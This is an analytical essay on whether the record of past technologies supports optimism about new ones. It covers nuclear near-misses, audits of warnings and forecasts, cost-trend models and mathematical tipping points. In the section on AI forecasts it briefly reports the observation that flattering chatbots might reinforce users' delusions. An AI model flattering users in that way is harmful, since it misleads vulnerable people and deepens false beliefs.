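On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was almost unbearable. Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to get the torpedo ready. In Orlov's account, Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm Savitsky down.

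Captains of other submarines on the same mission have doubted that Savitsky came near to firing. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the dangerous moment came later, when the submarine had surfaced and US aircraft were firing close to it. Historians therefore disagree about whether Savitsky gave a serious order or briefly lost his temper, and about whether he needed other officers' agreement to fire. No one knows whether sinking an American ship would have led to a full nuclear war.

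Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radar also showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

It is well established that the alarm occurred and that Petrov called it false, but analysts disagree about what would have happened if he had reported an attack. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who studies Russian nuclear forces, thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for radar to confirm it. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, believed that leaders with only minutes to decide would probably have retaliated. US–Soviet relations were at their worst in twenty years, and Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner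 earlier that month.

### Luck or safeguards

Optimists can read such stories as proof that the safeguards work. Quillette, for example, describes an "intricate apparatus," exposed by crises, that has so far prevented catastrophe. Pessimists attribute the same outcomes to luck. The fact that no war followed is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

The cases differ in how many independent checks remained when somebody stopped the sequence. If Podvig is right, the radar would have corrected a wrong decision by Petrov's colleagues. Petrov was close to being the last check if Blair is right, and then it matters a great deal who was on duty. Petrov believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. For B-59, the question is whether a different senior officer would have calmed the captain.

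It also helps to count the alarms that stopped earlier. In 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that American missile warning systems had produced 3,703 routine alarms in 18 months, 147 that required officers to consider whether an attack was under way, and four that went further. So about 4 percent of alarms passed the first stage and about 3 percent of those passed the second, as we would expect if the safeguards were working. But as an illustration, if the next stage also let 3 percent through, an alarm would get past it about once every 12 years. Both sides can therefore find support in the same figures.

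Finally, safeguards, unlike luck, should improve after a near miss. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because messages had taken hours during the Cuban crisis, and the Americans moved their warning-system tests to a separate site after a training tape caused a false alarm in 1979. Both changes support the optimist. But the public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s, and about B-59's torpedo and its captain's outburst later still, and others cannot learn from a failure that its witnesses have to keep secret. The evidence as a whole suggests that the safeguards worked but sometimes relied too much on one person, and the degree of that reliance probably differed between the two countries.

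The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and is about 12,000 today. Nielsen points out that the remaining warheads could still destroy every city with more than 100,000 people. The correction is therefore incomplete, and the final outcome of this technology is unknown.

### The best case for optimism

Five troubled technologies are a poor guide to technology as a whole. Global life expectancy at birth was about 30 years around 1800 and is about 73 today. Average income per person, adjusted for inflation, is about fourteen times what it was in 1820. In Britain, where the weavers starved and life expectancy stood still for fifty years, people can now expect to live to about 81. Descendants of the people who lost most have shared in these gains. Technology was not the only cause, but it is hard to imagine the gains without engines, fertiliser, clean water and vaccines.

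*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) is the best-known review of what people feared from new technologies. It covers three worries, mostly among economists between the late eighteenth and early twentieth centuries: that machines would take people's jobs, that technology would harm human welfare morally, and that invention was running out. The moral worry has almost reversed, from a fear that factory work would dehumanise workers to a fear that having no work will. The worry about invention running out also has a bad record. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen suggested that growth might be over, not long before the fastest growth in American history. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Mokyr and Vickers describe a history of rising living standards and "largely failed predictions" of calamity.

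The optimists don't claim that everyone gained. Mokyr and colleagues accept that, by many estimates, British labourers waited longer than an average working lifetime for wages to catch up with productivity. They also think bad working conditions were a bigger problem in the early factories than a shortage of work. Schneider objects that economic historians, Mokyr among them, have been too quick to doubt that machines ever caused mass unemployment, because they overlooked the women who worked as spinners. He has a good case for that episode. But he also calls it atypical, since few technologies replace such a common job or improve so fast. His objection therefore leaves most of the optimists' reading intact.

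An optimist can add that people seem to have become better at correcting mistakes. The weavers could not vote or legally form a union. Lead poisoned children for fifty years before governments did much about it. Countries agreed on a treaty to limit CFCs 13 years after scientists first warned about them, before most people had suffered any harm. The corrections for lead and CFCs came within about fifteen years of each other, soon after the United States and other rich countries created environmental agencies and began measuring pollution routinely. Perhaps governments handled lead badly in the 1920s because they lacked those institutions. If so, the older failures are less relevant to new technologies than they look.

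In 1955, the year after Castle Bravo, the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on nuclear weapons, wrote that humanity had faced similar trials before and seemed able to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble" (quoted in Nielsen (2024), *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). But he said the next trials might be harder, because people had absorbed rapid change in the past by spreading over a larger area, and the new technologies already affected the whole Earth.

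This argument is strong for living standards but much weaker for poisons and weapons. Mokyr and colleagues review fears about work, morals and growth, and the fact that those fears didn't come true is little evidence about whether a new chemical is safe. Income figures also can't include the damage from a nuclear war that hasn't happened.

### Which cases, and up to when

A writer can reach almost any verdict by choosing which cases to study, just as people who cite the false alarm over coffee choose an example that suits them. The five cases here are also not fully independent, because two involve the same inventor. A fixed rule for choosing cases would help. It would also help with warnings, which researchers have tried to count systematically.

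Judgments about a past technology also depend on which people and places are counted. Accounts of the British textile industry usually focus on Britain, but the cotton came largely from elsewhere. The American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson criticise some histories of the industry for praising this supply without mentioning the enslaved people who grew it, many of whom their owners had forcibly moved across the South. Mechanical spinning raised the demand for their labour. They suffered more for cheap cloth than any weaver did, but British wage series don't include them.

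Choosing a different end date can reverse the verdict on a technology, even when the facts are not in dispute. A historian would have called textile machinery a disaster for weavers in 1820 and a blessing for workers in 1900. In 1915 horses seemed to have benefited from industrialisation. By 1960 leaded petrol had powered a generation of cars with no harm that most doctors could see, and CFCs had made kitchens safer. Optimists tend to end their accounts after a recovery and pessimists just before one, so it is fair to ask both why they chose that date.

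When a case is finished, as with leaded petrol in cars, it is best to report the whole history, including the harm, how long it lasted, and the eventual gain. Nobody can do that for nuclear weapons, because they can remain dangerous for as long as somebody keeps them. They have existed for 81 years, which is long enough to judge a refrigerant, but even CFCs looked safe for 46 years before anyone noticed the damage they were doing.

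## How past warnings and forecasts fared

Examples of both accurate and mistaken warnings are easy to find. A few researchers have instead collected warnings and forecasts in bulk and counted how many were right. Their results depend heavily on which ones they collect and what they count as right.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Under the *precautionary principle*, governments act against a plausible serious danger before anyone has proved it. Critics say this leads them to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this criticism in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007) by searching for examples in the critics' writings and elsewhere. They found 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that only four really were false alarms.

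A case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted against the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later science must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not there. These four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a leaf blight to ruin much of the crop. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before.
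- In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans against a swine flu that never spread.
- In 1977 the US government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- American regulators were slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs and has proved safe to eat.

The decision to vaccinate against swine flu rested on too few cases. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that every previous new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 also suggested an eleven-year cycle, so another seemed likely before the end of the 1970s. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and some died of its side effects.

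In about a third of the 88 cases, the danger was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged mountain spruce forests in the eastern United States, though two books had dismissed it as a scare. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. The rest included alarms that governments never acted on and cases where the critics had considered only one of several dangers.

The researchers collected only warnings that somebody had already called false. Their finding that just four of the 88 were false shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it can't be used to estimate how often warnings in general come true.

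The first condition also excludes some obvious mistakes. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Much larger studies found no link, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. Hansen and colleagues don't count this as a false alarm, because no government restricted the vaccine. They leave out a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer for the same reason. That makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but anyone making the argument from false alarms should count mistaken warnings whether or not governments acted on them.

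Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study counts many risks as real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. For instance, it treats regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and disputed statistical links as proven causes, so a danger that doesn't exist could count as real.

It is also very hard to prove that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Hansen and Tickner listed mobile phones as an unsettled case because nobody had yet studied long-term use well enough. In 2024 a large review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so that case now looks much more like a false alarm. Other unsettled cases may also come to look like false alarms as evidence accumulates.

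Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also suggest that some industries deliberately dismiss real dangers as scares, which would help explain why critics' lists contain so many of them. But a sample of this kind can't support their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Their chapter appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes on how governments respond to warnings. The first, from 2001, contained 14 case studies, all of dangers that people had ignored for too long. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. The second volume has 20 case studies, including leaded petrol. Both volumes help explain how warnings go unheeded. But the agency chose the cases for their lessons, so they are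 little help in estimating how often this happens, just as the critics' lists are little help in estimating how often warnings are false alarms.

### Thirty-one warnings that someone else chose

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources, describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur assessed 31 health warnings from a list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published the list in 1977, so Mazur could not pick cases to suit his conclusion. With nearly thirty years of further evidence, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not valid.

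That is 58 percent, although with so few cases the underlying share could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. It is still strong evidence against the idea that warnings about technology are nearly always wrong, but it gives little support for trusting them all.

Mazur also found that true and false warnings usually differed from the start. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that came when the news was already full of other health scares were less likely to be true, but the amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it proved true. These patterns have important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, which proved true although she wrote as a journalist and citizen, soon after two other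 famous alarms.

None of this gives a base rate for warnings about the end of civilisation. People who warned about saccharin or DDT expected illness and dead wildlife, and most of them could cite some direct evidence. Warnings of extinction are much rarer, and the record can't include one that came true because nobody would have survived to record it.

### "The Doomers Were Right"

The blog post *The Doomers Were Right* (algon33, 2025) argues that many warnings people now laugh at correctly predicted changes that people later came to accept. Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory, and educated people did stop memorising epic poems. Machines did put textile workers out of work. algon33 thinks most of these changes were worth it, but that our ancestors would probably find our lives poorer in many ways. For example, we rarely sing together for entertainment, and children no longer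 roam alone.

The essay shows that "the warning was wrong" can mean either that the predicted change didn't happen or that it happened and people now like the result. In the second case, the people who approve have grown up with the change, which may have shaped what they value. Someone who has never recited an epic, for example, can't easily judge what was lost. Their judgement may be right, but it isn't independent evidence that the change was good.

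The essay is less convincing as a count of past warnings. It asserts without evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. One reader replied with a list of failed predictions, including the many dates set for the Rapture and the claim that Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to satanism. The reader pointed out that picking examples on either side proves nothing, and that anyone who wants to refute the sceptics needs unbiased data. This is a fair criticism of both lists. Mazur's sample comes closer to unbiased data, though it covers only health.

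The year 2000 computer bug is a harder case because programmers repaired so much software beforehand. Comparing the United States with countries that did little about the bug can't settle how bad it would have been without those repairs. Some people argue that those countries had few problems either, but they often used software that Americans had already repaired, or had fewer computers.

### Scoring technology forecasts

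Forecasts of what engineers will build are easier to check than warnings, provided they include a date. Carie Mullins ran the largest audit of such forecasts for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence. Forecasters generally did better than random guessing. Only two of the nine features the team examined made a significant difference: the forecasting method and the time horizon. Forecasts based on numerical trends did best, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Even so, the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

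In a related study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues, including Mullins, found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is surprising, because people often complain that technologists promise things too soon.

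Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. If someone predicted in 1990 that a device would appear in 2000, it had to appear between 1997 and 2003. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the window was six years on either side. Even with this wider window, only 14 percent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 to 39 percent of shorter ones.

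Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a far better result. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a war novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them. The average score was 76 percent.

| Audit | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1–10 | Event within 30% of the predicted time | 38–39% |
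| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente, mental health care | 30 | Event did or did not happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Albright, computers and communications | 33 | Event happened by 2000 | about 80% |
| Albright, other fields | 33 | Same | under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | Technology existed by 2020 | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed anywhere in the world as a fully tested system, a product for sale or something in experimental use, even if it had arrived fifteen years early and no army had adopted it. The scientists could also award partial credit. Before the scoring, Kott and Perconti removed forecasters' caveats and dropped statements too vague to assess.

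Some of the 81 forecasts were also easy to get right, and some contradicted each other. One was that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while another was that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. A similar pair concerned electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, but one very probably would be.

The results for different kinds of technology are more informative, because the same scientists applied the same rule to each kind. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 87 percent, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65 percent. Albright found a similar difference in forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. He suggested that the difference arose because computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so people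 could extend the trend.

A more serious limitation, which Kott and Perconti describe, is that they did not count technologies nobody predicted. A forecaster could score 100 percent on a list that omitted the most important invention of the period. The same problem affects forecasts of harm. An audit of predictions made in 1930 about refrigerants would not have included damage to the ozone layer, because no one had thought of it.

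*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that it is hard to learn much from audits like these. Forecasters rarely say how confident they are, and auditors usually have no baseline to show how difficult the forecasts were. Without a baseline, a score of 76 percent could reflect great foresight or very safe predictions. The mental health study does allow a rough baseline, because its forecasters got 13 of 18 yes-or-no questions right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu reports that his 2022 review of famous futurists found both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong.

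### Where extrapolation works

Forecasts based on trends were the most accurate, so researchers have tested them in more detail using the prices of manufactured goods. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They used *hindcasting*, which means fitting a formula to the data available by some past year and checking its predictions against what happened next.

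Two of the formulas are well known. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = a × (total units made so far)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent. Wright's law predicted only slightly better than the other law, because production of these goods also tended to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every four years, a 20 percent cut per doubling is the same as a fall of about 5.4 percent a year, and no one can tell from the price alone which law holds. But only Wright's law implies that governments can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

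Farmer and François Lafond then asked how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), they studied 53 technologies and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift. Each year the cost falls by its usual percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. In the simplest version, the typical squared error of a forecast T years ahead is

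σ² × (T + T²/m),

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of years of past data. The T term comes from future shocks. The T²/m term comes from not knowing the true trend, and it grows much faster.

If yearly shocks are about 15 percent and the forecaster has ten years of data, a forecast for next year will typically be off by about 17 percent. The typical error grows to about a factor of two at ten years ahead and more than a factor of three at twenty. Once people forecast further ahead than their data go back, most of the squared error comes from misjudging the trend.

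In hindcasts, the errors for very different technologies fitted this pattern well once Farmer and Lafond had adjusted for how much each technology's costs fluctuated. This is probably the best evidence that past technologies can support precise predictions about new ones. But Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, and people seldom collect decades of prices for a product that failed. The method also predicts only costs. In 1925 it might have forecast the price of leaded petrol accurately, but it could not have predicted the harm the lead would do.

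### Sudden jumps

A random walk with modest shocks rarely produces a sudden leap. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for such leaps in past technologies. For each trend, it estimated the earlier rate of progress and measured any jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at that rate. For example, if the longest bridge span had been growing by 5 metres a year, a span 500 metres longer than the record would be a jump of 100 years.

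In a 2020 update, *Discontinuous Progress in History*, the group reported on 37 trends and found ten events that produced a clear jump of at least 100 years in one or more of them. They include:

- the steamship *Great Eastern*, by far the largest ship of its time;
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858;
- the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record;
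- the first nuclear weapons;
- a material discovered in 1987 that becomes superconducting at a much higher temperature than any before it.

Large jumps do happen, so an optimist can't assume that technology always advances smoothly. But ten jumps in 37 trends is not the rate for technology in general, because the group was searching for jumps and many of its trends came from people's suggestions of where to find one. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress can also mislead, because if a trend has barely moved for centuries, even a modest improvement equals hundreds of years of progress.

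Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure. In explosive power per kilogram, nuclear weapons made several thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but the group lacked the data to say whether there was a clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A jump in performance may also have little effect on society. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it failed as a passenger liner, and nobody built a larger ship for decades. It was more useful for laying a second transatlantic cable in 1866, another of the group's ten events.

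### Testing analogies

People who discuss new technologies often have no trend to extend, so they use analogies. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether analogies help. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked them to choose the outcome from a list. In one, artists had occupied a gallery to demand financial support from the government. In another, two countries had moved troops to their border in a dispute over water.

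Experts who relied on their judgement were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Others followed a procedure:

1. List similar past conflicts.
2. Rate how similar each one is to the new conflict.
3. Say which of the possible outcomes each past conflict would imply.

An administrator then used the outcome implied by the most similar case as the forecast, so the experts could not adjust it to fit their opinions. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time overall, and 60 percent of the time for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more, so the analogies may not fully explain their success.

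The experiment supports using analogies carefully, but it concerned decisions by small numbers of people in familiar kinds of dispute. Nobody has direct experience of two transformative technologies comparable to a new one. The procedure also can't correct a biased list of analogies. Green and Armstrong later applied the procedure to warnings about global warming. They gathered 26 earlier alarms that they considered similar and judged that none had been accurate. Mazur, using a list compiled by someone else, found that more than half of the warnings were valid.

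### What machines can do and what people do with them

Forecasters seem to be better at predicting what a technology will be able to do than how it will change society. A well-known example is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the development of AI that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, called the story's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought most of its predictions about social effects were wrong even in direction. For example, Kokotajlo had expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories. They report that he conceded the point in a podcast discussion with one of them.

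Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology's social effects can't be worked out from the technology alone, because they come from complicated interactions between the technology and the people who use it. Most observers did not foresee how many people would turn to chatbots for companionship, or that chatbots that flatter their users might reinforce delusions. Many did predict that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this had not happened.

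A single scenario is weak evidence, especially one that became famous because so much of it came true. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a stake in the result, since their view of AI depends on a large gap between what machines can do and how much they change the world. The division isn't perfect either, because Kokotajlo correctly predicted broad American restrictions on AI chip exports, which were a political decision. Still, the forecast audits fit the same pattern. Kott and Perconti scored whether a technology existed, not whether anyone adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and politics as well as engineering.

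Whether a technology turns out acceptably depends mostly on its social effects, so good technical forecasts are of limited help to both optimists and pessimists in predicting the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions should prepare to react quickly to effects they can't foresee. That is sensible advice for harms that develop slowly enough to leave time to react.

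## Mathematical models of abrupt change

Some simple equations describe a system that responds smoothly to a gradual change in conditions for a long time, then collapses after one more small change. If a society can behave this way, a slow increase in pollution or debt could cause sudden harm, although people often expect a slow cause to do harm slowly. A good record from the smooth period would then be weak evidence about what comes next.

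### A smooth cause and a sudden collapse

Suppose X measures how well a fishery is doing, relative to some reference level, and μ measures the pressure on it from fishing. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, uses the following equation, with random noise added, to study abrupt changes in the climate:

dX/dt = −(X² + μ)

The left side is the rate at which X changes, so X stays constant when the right side is zero. If μ is −1, this happens at X = 1 and X = −1. A fishery slightly above 1 declines and one slightly below 1 improves, so it returns to 1 after any small disturbance. Below −1, it declines without end, so −1 is a threshold.

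For any negative μ, the stable state is √(−μ) and the edge is −√(−μ). Small disturbances shrink at a rate of 2√(−μ), so at μ = −1 a disturbance halves in about 0.35 units of time. As μ rises towards zero, the stable state and the edge approach each other and recovery takes longer, an effect called critical slowing down. They meet at μ = 0, where the recovery rate reaches zero. When μ is positive, the right side is negative for every X, so no steady state exists and the fishery collapses. A change like this in the number or stability of steady states is a *bifurcation*.

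A forecaster who sees the stable state fall from 1 to 0.8 as μ rises from −1 to −0.64 might draw a straight line through the two points.

| Pressure μ | Stable state | Straight-line forecast | Recovery speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| −0.36 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| −0.04 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.39 | none |

At μ = −0.36 her forecast is off by only 0.04, which she might well blame on poor measurements. At μ = 0.1 she still forecasts a steady state at a reassuring 0.39, but there no longer is one.

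She would have done much better by measuring how fast the fishery recovers from small disturbances. The squares of the first two recovery speeds are 4 and 2.56, and a straight line through them reaches zero at exactly μ = 0. This method works only if she already knows that the system has this kind of threshold. Researchers have tested slowing recovery as a warning sign in real systems, with mixed results.

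The collapse can also lag behind its cause. In one example, Lohmann raises μ steadily from −1 to 1 over 15 units of time. Without noise, X is still above zero two units after μ has passed the threshold, when μ is already about 0.27. Even if μ stopped rising at that point, X would still collapse.

### When going back is not enough

In Lohmann's equation, X falls forever, but a real system usually settles into some other state. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, use an equation that has one:

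dx/dt = 3x − x³ + λ

Here λ is the outside condition, and the system has two stable states whenever λ is between −2 and 2. Suppose λ is 0 and x is in the lower state, at −1.73. As λ rises to 2, x rises gradually to −1. Beyond that the lower state no longer exists, so x jumps to about 2. If λ then returns to 0, x falls only to 1.73, because the upper state exists there too. To bring x back down to the lower state, λ has to fall past −2, a drop of 4 from where the jump occurred.

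*Hysteresis* means that the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. For example, a village shop may close when the rent rises by a tenth and stay closed when the rent falls again, because the shopkeeper has sold the shelves and the customers have got used to driving to town.

In a system with hysteresis, removing the cause of a change may not bring back the old state, so being able to withdraw a new technology does not guarantee that its effects can be reversed. Recovery can also be slow without hysteresis. The ozone layer, for example, is healing slowly, but as far as scientists can tell it does recover as CFCs disappear.

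### Two equally good states

A different equation shows how a system can end up in a state that nothing in its rules favours:

dx/dt = μx − x³

If μ is negative, the only steady state is x = 0, and it is stable. If μ is positive, x = 0 is unstable, and there are two stable states at √μ and −√μ. The equation is symmetric between them, but the system has to end up in one of them, which physicists call *broken symmetry*. A difference too small to notice can decide which one. At μ = 1, a system that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.9 after about 7.6 units of time, while one that starts at −0.001 reaches −0.9.

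A familiar example is which side of the road people drive on. Left and right work equally well, and when there are few cars the choice hardly matters, but heavy traffic requires everyone to use the same side. Someone who understood cars perfectly still couldn't deduce which side a country would choose.

This change is continuous, unlike the collapse of the fishery. Just after μ passes zero, the two new states are close to the old one, and if μ goes back below zero, x returns to 0. Broken symmetry makes the direction of a change hard to predict, but the change may still be gradual and harmless.

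In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) used broken symmetry to argue that large systems behave in ways that are not evident from the laws of their parts. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, in which a nitrogen atom sits on one side of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The laws of physics are the same for both sides, and the nitrogen passes through the triangle about 30 billion times a second, so over time it spends equal time on each. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, makes the equivalent switch only a tenth as often. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do. Some crystals have a positive and a negative end, and although swapping the ends would leave the energy unchanged, the crystal would not do this by itself even in the age of the universe.

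Anderson fully accepted that large things obey the same laws as their parts, but he denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out what large things will do. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, for 30 years before they explained it. In a later article published by the American Institute of Physics (1991), Anderson called his essay an early manifesto for studying how complexity develops out of simplicity.

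This is a good reason not to assume that a technology will affect a hundred million users just as it affected the first thousand. But it doesn't show that the new behaviour will be sudden or bad. One of Anderson's examples is the rigidity of solids, which makes a large collection of atoms more resistant to disturbance. It also doesn't show that the behaviour of large systems is unknowable, since physicists eventually explained superconductivity. And Anderson warned that there may be "no useful parallel" between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears in cultures.

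### Three causes of tipping

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish tipping caused by bifurcation, by noise and by the rate of change. They produce all three in one very simple model of a planet's temperature, in which cooling causes more ice to form, and the ice reflects sunlight, which cools the planet further.

To produce tipping by bifurcation in the model, the sun is dimmed each year by 0.04 percent of its original brightness. The planet cools gradually for about 600 years, until the sun has lost about 24 percent of its brightness. The warm state then disappears and the planet freezes. The fishery collapses by the same mechanism, with fishing in place of the dimming sun.

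Tipping by noise can happen without any change in conditions. Even if the sun stays constant, random fluctuations eventually push the temperature past the edge. In the fishery equation, a sudden shock has to lower X by more than 2 to cause a collapse when μ is −1, but by only 0.4 when μ is −0.04. Many small shocks can also add up to a collapse. If they arrive continually with a strength of σ = 0.5, a standard approximation gives an average wait of about 135,000 units of time before a collapse at μ = −1, and only about 900 at μ = −0.64. Collapse becomes nearly 150 times more frequent, although the stable state falls only from 1 to 0.8. A long period without a collapse at μ = −1 would therefore be a very misleading guide to the risk at μ = −0.64.

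Zhang, Kuehn and Hallerberg (2015), in *Predictability of Critical Transitions*, write that jumps caused purely by noise are "very difficult, if not impossible, to predict", because they can happen without the system first becoming less stable. A nuclear war started by the false alarm Petrov received in 1983 would have been somewhat like such a jump, because no trend in the preceding years could have revealed that the satellites would fail that night. Bad relations between Washington and Moscow may still have made such an error more dangerous, as a higher μ does in the equation.

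### The same change, made faster

*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that the standard theory of tipping points assumes conditions change infinitely slowly. Real conditions change faster than that, and a system can survive a slow change but fail under a fast change of the same size. Ashwin and colleagues show this with a model planet by altering how its reflectivity depends on its temperature, always between the same two settings. The temperature recovers when the parameter that controls the speed of the change is 0.18 per year, but never recovers when it is 0.19.

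Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, study an equation that makes the reason easier to see:

dx/dt = (x + y)² − 1

Here y is the outside condition, which rises smoothly from 0 to 3. For any fixed y, the stable state is −1 − y and the edge is 1 − y. As y rises, the stable state moves from −1 to −4 and the edge from 1 to −2. They stay 2 apart, and the recovery speed near the stable state is always 2. The system therefore has no bifurcation and doesn't show critical slowing down, a warning sign of one.

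If y rises slowly, x keeps up with the stable state as it moves down to −4. But if y jumped to 3 all at once, x would still be at −1, past the edge, which would now be at −2, and it would move away from the stable state permanently. The system survives only if the middle 80 percent of the rise takes longer than about 1.1 units of time.

If y keeps rising at a constant speed v, the gap between x and the moving stable state settles at 1 − √(1 − v). At v = 0.75 the gap is 0.5, which is safe. At any speed above 1, the square root has no real value, so the gap never settles and the system must eventually fail. y can exceed this limit only briefly without causing a failure. In the smooth rise from 0 to 3, its speed can reach almost 3 because it soon slows down.

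Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, find the same behaviour in models of a food chain, an ocean current and a power grid. They also describe a near-blackout in Britain during England's 1990 World Cup semi-final (which they call Euro 1990). The national grid had prepared for a surge in demand at the end of the match but had not allowed for extra time and penalties. When the match finally ended, demand rose too quickly for controllers to react in time. Ritchie and colleagues say only that this was "arguably" rate-induced tipping, and showing more would take detailed records of the grid. But the controllers could plausibly have supplied the same peak if it had built up over an hour.

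The speed of change also matters for jobs, even without a threshold. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of those in a steady trade retire each year. A trade can therefore shrink by 2 percent a year without dismissing anybody. If it shrinks by 10 percent a year, about 7.5 percent of its workers have to leave each year before they are ready to retire, though the trade eventually loses the same number of jobs.

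For the argument from past technologies, the most important lesson of the models is that what matters is how fast a change is compared with the response to it. Steam power, electricity and the tractor each took decades to spread. Societies absorbed them, which is evidence about changes at that speed but much weaker evidence about an equally large change that takes five years. An optimist can reply that societies may adapt faster now too, and that would help. Chaparro-Pedraza (2021), in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, found that model ecosystems whose species evolve quickly are less sensitive to the speed of change. So the optimist needs evidence that courts, schools and regulators have sped up roughly as much as the technology has.

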